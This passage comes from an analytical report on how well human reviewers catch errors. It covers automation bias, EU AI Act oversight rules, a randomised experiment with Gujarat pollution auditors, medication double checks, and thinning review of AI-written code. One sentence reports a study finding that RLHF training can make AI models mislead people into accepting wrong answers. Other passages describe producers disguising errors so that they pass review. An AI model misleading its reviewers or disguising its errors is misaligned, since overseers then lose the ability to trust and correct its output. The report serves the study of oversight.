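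Liu and colleagues conclude that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation can help a reviewer check the machine's reasoning against the evidence, but if it is persuasive, checking can seem unnecessary. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch also suggested showing the probability of each output and teaching people how the system reaches its conclusions. Moehring's fact-checkers saw a probability but used it poorly, so displaying one is not enough.

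Knowing a subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer may protect reviewers more than knowing that AI can be wrong. The 44 physicians made worse decisions with faulty advice despite having taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In the breast-imaging simulation, the odds of following wrong advice were 91% lower for advanced trainees than for early-stage ones. The advanced trainees had more medical training, including a completed placement in breast imaging, but not more training about AI. However, the study was small, and the trainees were not randomly assigned to their level of experience.

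Imposing accountability also had little effect. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this did not significantly change how well they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and made fewer errors, whether or not they had been told they would be held accountable. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this finding does not show that encouraging the feeling would reduce errors.

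Moehring proposes another approach, which is to train AI systems to concentrate on information that people are not already using. The systems' errors would then be less closely related to people's errors, so people who treat AI advice as independent evidence would be less mistaken. This is still a proposal, and it would face the problem of trust that Amin and colleagues describe.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

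Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

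Knowing that a system is unreliable is unlikely to help reviewers much. Skitka's students knew that their aid was unreliable, and even thought it less reliable than it was, but they missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. To find out whether its oversight works, a company would have to compare how often its reviewers catch the system's errors with how often they catch the same errors when working without the system.

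Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation prevents the second person from copying the first, but the machine's proposed match can still mislead both in the same way if they have already seen it.

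## Evidence on conflicting incentives

A reviewer may recognise an error and still have a reason to let it through. She may also have a reason not to look, and the person whose work she reviews may have a reason to make errors hard to see. These conflicts affect different parts of the estimate:

| Conflict | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| The party under review pays or chooses the reviewer | The miss rate on items the reviewer examines |
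| The reviewer earns more by working fast or approving items | The share of items the reviewer actually reads |
| The producer earns more by passing review than by being right | The kind of error produced, and so how easy it is to catch |

A reviewer's incentives to skip the work and to ignore its results often occur together. For example, a factory that wants a clean report may hire an auditor for less than it costs to take measurements, which gives the auditor both incentives.

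### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and boiler exhaust. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they and the state regulator changed the auditors' incentives. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

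The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
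- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The results can be expressed in the terms used for other kinds of review if an "error" is a reading above the legal limit and a "miss" is an auditor's report that it was within the limit:

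| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| False passes (the difference) | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Implied miss rate | 65% | 14% |

False passes fell by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%. The miss rates, calculated here from the paper's regression estimates, are approximate because the false passes are net of any readings that auditors wrongly reported as too high. Only about 70% of factories in each group submitted a report, but adjusting for which ones did still gave a reduction of 19 percentage points.

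The pattern of readings suggests that auditors made many of them up. Under the old system, 73% of their readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for the factory to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Only 19% of the re-checks were in that range, and 59% were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. An honest auditor could also have reported a lower figure than the re-checker, because they visited on different days and the factory, knowing when the auditor was coming, could have run more cleanly that day.

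The new system reduced this practice but did not end it. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

### The same auditors under different rules

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new one. The difference therefore can't be due to more honest or more skilful firms joining the new system. It also counts against some researchers' view that auditors who are close to their clients find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

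A miss rate used to estimate an escape rate therefore reflects the incentives the reviewer had when it was measured. A rate measured while the reviewer answers to an independent body may be far too low once she answers to the people whose work she checks.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect their pay. But the pay change applied to all auditors in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

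Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the average price under the old system. Without re-checks, an auditor could have collected the higher fee and still invented the readings.

### How the factories responded

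About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (standard error 0.10). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the top 0.5% of readings reduces the difference to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a record of violations and their other samples were also high.

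The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The factories that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

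So the error rate (the share of readings above the limit) hardly changed, but the worst errors became smaller. An estimate that counts every error equally would leave out most of this benefit. The response also shows that the producer's behaviour can link the error rate and the miss rate, as in an inspection game.

The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the improvement might fade over a longer period, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

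### Garages that compete for customers

Car owners in New York State have their emissions tested at private garages, most of which also do repairs. A garage that fails a car risks losing a customer. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities. Those with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Leniency increased with each additional competitor up to about the sixth, though by less each time. New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

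This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned competitors to garages at random. Garages tend to have more competitors in densely populated areas, where cars and their owners may differ in other ways. Nobody independently re-checked the tests either, so a higher pass rate could mean cleaner cars or more lenient testing. Bennett and colleagues argue that differences between vehicles are very unlikely to explain the pattern. Their best evidence is that competition had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, which we wouldn't expect if garages with many competitors just tested cleaner cars.

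Even if the effect is causal, it comes from more competition between garages, not from customers paying, since customers also pay in a town with only one garage. A comparison with government-run testing stations would bear more directly on who should pay the reviewer.

The paper also cites estimates from California, Mexico and New York that testers fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. In a separate study, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as stricter emissions limits took effect. Such a sudden improvement looks more like the result of manipulated tests than of repairs.

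Letting producers choose among reviewers can raise the miss rate even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each garage misses 20% of faulty cars, independently of the others. If a car has to pass at two garages, only 4% of faulty cars get through. But if the owner can try a second garage after failing at the first, and needs only one pass, 36% get through. With up to five attempts, the figure is 67%. Adding reviewers therefore reduces undetected errors only if rejections count, and increases them if the producer can discard unfavourable reviews.

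### When fees need not corrupt

Many reviewers depend on fees from the people they review, but that doesn't mean they all lie. A company that wants to convince investors needs an auditor whom investors believe, so an auditor may earn more by being strict. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few large auditing firms, but say recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulation.

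Credit ratings illustrate both points. The paper describes a comparison of ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. The effect of its fees seems to have varied by client, so knowing only that the reviewed party pays is little help in estimating the size of the bias.

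The threat of punishment can also keep a reviewer honest, but only if someone can discover the misconduct. Gujarat already had strict rules before the experiment. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could remove anyone who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors missed about 65% of excessive readings, and the regulator considered the audits unreliable and gave most of them only a cursory look.

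As in the inspection game, whether an auditor does better by reporting honestly depends on the chance of a re-check and on how his loss from exposure compares with his gain from a false pass. To deter cheating, the loss has to be more than five times the gain at the experiment's 20% re-check rate, and more than a hundred times the gain if the regulator re-checks only 1% of readings. Repeated cheating is easier to deter. If the regulator selects 20% of readings independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten falsified readings will be re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One mismatch may be weak evidence of cheating, since pollution varies from day to day, but a consistent bias across many readings is hard to explain that way.

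The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that fees are dangerous when a strict reviewer loses business and a lenient one is unlikely to get caught. It does not show that whoever pays the reviewer always gets the result they want. Changing who pays protects strict reviewers from losing business, and re-checks make lenient reviewers more likely to get caught. Duflo and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary, because a factory that chose its own auditor would still value a reputation for leniency, and an unmonitored auditor could still take a bribe.

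### Reviewers rewarded for speed or approval

Reviewers may also skip checks when they aren't paid enough to do them, as the old audit prices in Gujarat suggest. Factories that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors often didn't take all the required measurements. Gujarat limited each four-person team to 15 factories a year, but a workload limit cannot make thorough work profitable if the price is too low.

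This is indirect evidence about time pressure, because the same auditors also had a reason to please their clients. The studies mentioned earlier, in which faster programmers and proofreaders found fewer errors, are also inconclusive, since fast workers may differ from slower ones in other ways. An organisation could learn more by giving randomly chosen reviewers a lower quota and comparing how many planted errors each group misses.

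The arithmetic is simple once the share of items that a reviewer reads is known. If she approves everything she doesn't read, and chooses what to skip without regard to whether it contains an error, then

overall miss rate = share not read + share read × miss rate when reading

The reviewer in the original worked example misses 20% of the errors in the items she reads. If a quota leads her to read only 60% of the items, her overall miss rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52%. In the batch of 10,000 items, 260 errors pass undetected instead of 100. More training would then help less, because she would miss 40% of the errors even if she caught every one in the items she read.

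Her false-alarm rate also falls, from 10% to 6%, because she never rejects an item she hasn't read. A manager might think she still reads everything but has become more lenient. The false-alarm rate could in theory distinguish the two. In the signal detection model, a reviewer with the same sensitivity who reached a 52% miss rate only by raising her threshold would have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

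An easier test is to plant errors so obvious that anyone who reads the item will notice them. If the reviewer misses 40% of them, she is probably not reading, or not taking in, about 40% of the work. Records of which files she opened are less reliable, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

Skipping also creates dependence between reviewers when they skip the same items. Suppose two people each read 60% of the items and miss 20% of the errors in what they read. Together they miss 27% of errors if they choose what to skip independently, but about 42% if they skip the same items, perhaps because those documents are the longest. A second reviewer with the same quota may therefore add less protection than one who reads only the items the first reviewer skipped.

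A reward for approval instead gives the reviewer a reason to pass doubtful items that she has read, as the garages do when they want to keep a customer. An organisation that pays for each approved item creates this conflict even if the reviewer never meets the producer.

### Producers rewarded for passing review

A producer who needs to pass a review can improve the work or make its faults harder to see. Bennett and colleagues describe temporary adjustments that let a car pass an emissions test without fixing the cause of the pollution. A factory could similarly turn on its pollution controls only for the auditor's visit. Some emissions testers measure the exhaust of a different car, and a covert investigation in Salt Lake City in 2001 found nearly 10% of facilities doing this.

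*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training an AI model on human approval can also make people more likely to accept wrong answers, even when no one intends to deceive them. The effect may be larger or smaller in newer models.

The consequence for the estimate is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a batch of 10,000 items contains 250 obvious errors, of which reviewers miss 10%, and 250 persuasive errors, of which they miss 60%. The producer then gets rid of 200 obvious errors, either by correcting them or by turning them into persuasive ones:

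| | Before | Obvious errors corrected | Obvious errors disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive errors | 250 | 250 | 450 |
| Error rate | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 35% | 52% | 55% |
| Errors caught | 325 | 145 | 225 |
| Errors that escape | 175 | 155 | 275 |

In both cases reviewers catch fewer errors, so a manager who counts rejections will think the work has improved. It has improved in the first case, but by much less than the manager would conclude from the count. In the second, undetected errors have risen by more than half.

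Multiplying the new error rate by the old miss rate would underestimate the number of undetected errors in both cases, giving 105 instead of 155 in one and 175 instead of 275 in the other. If the manager plants errors in the original mix, the coincident-failure ratio will be about 1.5 in one case and 1.6 in the other. The manager can infer from the ratio that the remaining errors are harder to catch, but can barely tell correction from disguise. To tell them apart, someone has to estimate the error rate itself by examining a random sample of the work more thoroughly than the ordinary reviewers do.

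The producer's reward should also not depend on the sample. If the producer learns to satisfy the more thorough examiners too, those examiners' results will eventually have the same problem.

### Who will audit AI companies

New laws in Illinois and California regulate auditors of AI companies but leave much of the first conflict in place. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The developer chooses and may pay the auditor, but payment can't depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the report with any permitted redactions, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters,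 2026) will require auditors who check AI systems' compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. They may not audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable fees alone don't count as such an interest. People conducting an audit also may not seek a job with the company during it, or have worked for the company on the matter under audit in the previous 12 months. The law leaves the choice of auditor to the company. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed it together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. These rules prevent some obvious conflicts, but the audit provisions in SB 315 and AB 1405 don't include random assignment, central payment or routine re-checks, and an auditor in Illinois may still hope that the developer will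 hire him again the next year.

### From pollution audits to the review of AI output

The Gujarat results probably apply best where the reviewer knows how to find the errors and someone else can check the reviewer's conclusions. Someone checking the figures in an AI-written financial brief is in roughly that position. She may have reason to skip looking up the original figures if her employer wants the brief to go out quickly, and a colleague can repeat the lookups to see whether she did them.

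Much other AI output is harder to judge. The re-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, using the same methods, and the legal limit defined a violation. But two experts may disagree about whether medical advice or a legal argument contains an error. Paying reviewers to match a second reviewer's opinion could then teach them to predict that opinion, including its mistakes.

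Incentives also can't make up for a lack of skill. The auditing firms took accurate readings much more often under the new system, so they had the skill. The journal referees in the experiments with planted errors missed about 70% of major errors even though the papers' authors weren't paying them, so removing a conflict of interest would do little to help such reviewers. Telling the pilots discussed earlier that they were accountable also had little effect, although nobody tied their pay to measured accuracy.

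Independent payment and re-checks will therefore not necessarily cut the miss rate of AI reviewers by four-fifths. How much they help depends on what share of current misses occur because reviewers are unwilling to look for or report errors, rather than because they fail to recognise them. An organisation could estimate this share by giving the same reviewers comparable planted errors under two sets of incentives, much as the Gujarat firms worked under two systems at once.

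Re-checking is also less informative when undetected errors are rare. Under the old audit system, 100 re-checks would have exposed about 29 false passes. If 1% of an AI system's outputs contain an error that passes review, 100 re-checks will expose about one. In 300 re-checks, a reviewer with an escape rate of 0.5% would be expected to have missed one or two errors, and a reviewer with a rate of 2% would be expected to have missed six. An organisation that wants to reward its reviewers for accuracy may need to plant errors, because waiting for enough natural ones could take years.

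## What working review processes show

Duflo and her colleagues could count false passes in Gujarat because engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. Most organisations never repeat a review. They learn that an error got through only if it causes trouble or somebody happens to notice it, so what they can count is

known escaped errors = number of items × escape rate × share of escaped errors that someone later discovers

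The last factor is usually unknown and may be small. Researchers can therefore learn more about the escape rate from a field study the more thoroughly they look for errors that nobody in the organisation had noticed.

### Double checks of medication

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded each drug and dose, and how the second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared these notes with the patients' records. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy,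 except giving a drug at the wrong time. This method finds errors that the nurses never noticed, and error rates can be calculated over all observed doses.

Hospital policy required the two nurses to check separately, without telling each other what they expected to find. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 (1.0%) were checked this way. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence her, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

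| | Doses | Share given with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Double check required and done | 3,332 | 40.5% |
| Double check required but incomplete or not done | 231 | 42.4% |
| Double check optional and done | 416 | 26.2% |
| Double check optional but incomplete or not done | 1,161 | 33.7% |

When policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower if it was done than if it was skipped, after adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

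The observers counted errors in the doses that patients received, so the study does not directly measure how many errors the second nurse missed. A rough estimate is possible if the first nurse is assumed to make errors as often in double-checked doses as in doses without a full double check. About 93% of the doses that were wrong before the second check would then still have been wrong after it. The favourable end of the confidence interval is 76%, which is still well above the 50% that Swain and Guttmann's handbook gives for a partner who also reads out the instructions.

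These estimates probably understate how well the second nurse catches errors. Some errors, such as setting an infusion to run too fast, can happen after the check. The comparison group also included doses with incomplete checks, which may have caught some errors.

Double checks looked more useful where they were optional. The odds of an error were 29% lower with an optional double check than without one (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%), although only seven of these 416 checks were independent. One explanation is that nurses asked for a check when they were unsure, and a colleague who knows what the doubt is about can look harder at that point. This fits the finding that nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, so they may have made fewer errors because they were less rushed. The study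 adjusted for multitasking, but it couldn't adjust for everything that makes a nurse decide to ask.

It also can't show whether independent checks work, because the observers saw only 43 of them. Earlier research doesn't settle this either. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no significant association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients.

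### Why nurses rarely check independently

The Sydney policy described the independent procedure step by step, so vague rules are an unlikely explanation. The time required is a better one, since each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a newer systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers, along with the belief that the check is unnecessary.

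*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes these pressures in children's wards, based on observation and interviews. The rules required two signatures, and staff had come to use primed checks to get them. The researchers thought the process was "performative at best". One nurse, asked about a dose that had not changed for three shifts, said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

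This reasoning resembles that of the reviewer in Lijo's model, who stops checking when errors seem rare enough, and it may be sensible for a familiar drug. But two signatures on a record don't show whether the second nurse examined the dose or just agreed with what she had heard. Using such records to count independent checks in Sydney would have given a total of over 3,000, when there were 36.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

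Researchers can also look for errors after a review is over. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. They limited it to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in a proof, or a table that contradicts the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

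Some of these flags were wrong, and the checker also missed mistakes. To estimate how often the flags were right, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60% of these, its recall. The two figures together give an estimate of the true number:

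mistakes per paper = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5

Of these, the checker would have found about 3.9 and missed about 2.6. (Bianchi and colleagues say only that their count may be conservative. The correction is a calculation from their figures.)

The recall is the weakest part of this estimate. Mistakes in published papers have already got past the authors and usually several reviewers, so they may be harder to find than freshly planted ones. If the checker finds only 40% of them, the average paper contains 9.7 mistakes. If it finds 80%, perhaps because it is good at tedious comparisons that people skip, the average paper contains 4.8. The precision is less of a problem, but it also may not apply to all 2,500 papers, because all 60 papers in the sample had at least one flag that the checker marked as potentially serious. The study's own authors also judged the flags.

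Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker flagged potentially serious ones in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. Its ratings of seriousness often differed from those of human judges. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as potentially serious and the judges rated 86, with 62 in both groups. Some were certainly serious, including a faulty step that invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

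Peer reviewers missed practically all these mistakes, apart from any that authors introduced while revising. But the audit doesn't give the reviewers' miss rate, because nobody counted the mistakes they caught or those in papers they rejected. The 6.5 surviving mistakes could mean there were about 9.3 before review, if reviewers miss 70% as referees do in experiments with planted errors, or about 6.8, if they miss 95%.

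Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The checker flagged 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when Bianchi and colleagues restricted the check to the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't fully explain the trend. Authors may be making more mistakes, or reviewers may be catching fewer. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 for 2018 to 19,619 for 2026, and this growth could have caused both. 60 papers are too few to show whether the checker was equally accurate for every year.

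### Fabricated citations

Some lawyers have filed documents citing court cases that an AI system invented, and some researchers have submitted papers with references to articles that don't exist. These errors are unusually easy to confirm, since anyone can search for the case or article. Even so, the number of known fabricated citations is not a reliable measure of how often they get through review, because it leaves out the ones nobody has caught.

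Even a complete count of known cases has no suitable denominator. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of a million court filings, 500 are known to contain an invented case. If opponents and judges discover half of all such filings, there are 1,000 of them, or 0.1% of all filings, but if they discover only 2%, there are 25,000, or 2.5%. A rise in known cases could mean that lawyers are checking less carefully, or that more people are looking for invented cases.

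It also matters whose review the citation escaped. If a judge finds an invented case before ruling, the error got past the lawyer who signed the document but not past the court. A list of incidents that doesn't separate lawyers' misses from courts' catches can't describe how well either group reviews.

A random sample would solve most of these problems. If someone looked up every citation in 1,000 randomly chosen filings and found invented cases in ten of them, the rate would be about 1%, however many scandals had reached the news. Looking up citations would still miss real cases that don't support the lawyer's argument, because someone has to read the case to find those.

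### Reviewing AI-written code at volume

Software companies keep detailed records of their reviews. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before merging the change into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

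The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |
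| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These figures can be used to estimate how many errors the automated reviewers would have to catch, although none of them is a miss rate. If people miss 20% of the errors in changes they review and all the errors in changes they don't, they would have missed 29% of errors before and 46% after. For the combined miss rate to stay the same, the automated reviewers would need to catch about half of the errors in the changes they examine, assuming their misses are unrelated to those of people. If silent approvals catch no errors, people would have missed 69% of errors before and 83% after.

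Reviewers didn't treat AI-written changes more casually than others. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The fall in review coverage seems to have affected all code.

A larger but less detailed dataset also shows people reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organisations. In a typical quarter, the share reviewed by a person other than the author was 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use than for others. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may have less to do with how reviewers treat AI-written code than with which contributors use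 AI. For contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Part of that fall came from changes in which projects were active, and among projects active throughout, the typical figure was 40%.

Developers may be choosing sensibly which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that merge some changes without review. For changes written by AI agents, the unreviewed share was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. For changes written by people, it was between 8% and 14% for every type. If developers skip review for the changes least likely to contain errors, fewer errors escape than one would estimate from the average review rate. Leaving tests unreviewed may be unwise, though, because a faulty test can let through errors in later changes.

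### Why a flat revert rate is not a flat escape rate

*Reverts* (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas one might expect that share to rise if thinner review let more defects through. Each developer made more reverts than before, but the total number of pull requests grew faster. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

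The revert rate is an unreliable measure of how many defects escape review, because a revert happens only if someone notices the defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Suppose 5% of changes contain a defect that escapes review, and developers revert a fifth of those changes. The revert rate is 1%. If the escape rate doubles to 10% but developers revert only a tenth of the defective changes, the revert rate is still 1%.

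One reason to expect such a shift is that a developer whose AI tool can write a repair in minutes may prefer to fix a defect rather than undo the work. He and colleagues estimate that, at the April 2026 level of usage, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. Another reason is that people find it harder to notice defects in code that nobody has read closely.

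Growth lowers the measured revert rate when defects take time to appear. The company's volume rose by roughly 9% a month. If developers revert a change a month after merging it, dividing by the current month's larger total makes the rate about 8% too low. For most of the AI-written code, the rate would not include any defects that surface after a year.

If the escape rate stayed constant, the company would have 3.1 times as many undetected errors with 3.1 times as many changes, or more if the larger changes that AI writes each contain more errors. Experts could measure the escape rate directly by taking random samples of changes merged before and after the target and examining both equally thoroughly.

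### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A study of colonoscopy raises a different measurement problem because it counted what doctors found rather than what they missed. According to Gan and Gan, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures performed without AI at several medical centres before and after the centres introduced AI assistance. The share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This share is called the *adenoma detection rate*.

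The detection rate's denominator is all procedures, including those on patients who have no adenomas, so the rate corresponds to e × (1 − m), where e is the share of patients with an adenoma and m is the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds none. If 40% of patients had an adenoma both before and after, the miss rate rose from 29% to 44%. If 50% had one, it rose from 43% to 55%. But if the miss rate stayed at 29% and the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40% to about 32%, the detection rate would have fallen by the same amount.

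This last possibility matters because once a centre has AI, doctors may use it for some patients and not others, and those they examine without it may be healthier than average. Gan and Gan mention patient mix as one rival explanation, along with changes in effort and other conditions. For instance, a doctor who has lost no skill might search less patiently when the AI is off.

Doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients, a large enough fall to take seriously. But the two rates exclude procedures in which doctors used the AI, so we can't tell from them whether AI reduced the total number of missed adenomas.

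### How the field compares with the laboratory

In both observational studies and experiments, a second check often catches far fewer errors than it would if the two checks were independent. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, none of which they caught. In 14 cases, they checked the step that contained the error but didn't recognise it. The result is close to the estimate from the Sydney wards, although with only 29 errors, a true miss rate of 90% can't be ruled out.

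People aren't always more diligent in simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, health workers had to spot planted hazards while preparing an opioid. 55% identified a wrong drug, and 60% noticed a name that didn't match the patient's wristband. The typical participant did one of the seven steps in the double check.

Findings differ most clearly on how much a double check can achieve. In a randomised simulation included in the systematic review of medication checks, 33% of nurse pairs required to double-check caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of pairs not required to. For a wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. The Sydney study found no comparable benefit from required checks. The simulation may exaggerate the benefit, because the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin than with a sedative. But all the pairs told to double-check did so, and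 they had a gross error to find, whereas on the wards many errors were less obvious and many checks were done mainly to get a signature.

The software company's records also seem to conflict with the experiments, in which reviewers who skipped or skimmed work missed more planted errors. Reverts did not rise as a share of the company's pull requests. The automated reviewers may have made up the difference, or human reviewers may have been catching so few defects that their absence hardly mattered. The defects may also be there without anyone having found them.

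Field studies tend to underestimate escaped errors for several reasons, probably the largest being that many errors are never discovered. One trial in the systematic review used patients' charts and incident reports for 129,234 doses in an Australian geriatric unit. It recorded 3.0 errors per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.1 with a double check. In Sydney, observers found about 370 and 290 errors per 1,000 doses respectively, even among the lower-risk drugs for which a double check was optional. The Sydney study covered children and defined errors more broadly, but a hundredfold difference suggests that most errors never reach an incident report.

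Direct observation has smaller biases in the same direction. Nurses may work more carefully when someone is watching, and the Sydney observers stepped in if they saw a potentially dangerous error. An audit can also miss errors its method is bad at finding. A few biases have the opposite effect. About one in six of the AI checker's flags was wrong, and audits can wrongly attribute to reviewers errors that arose after the review.

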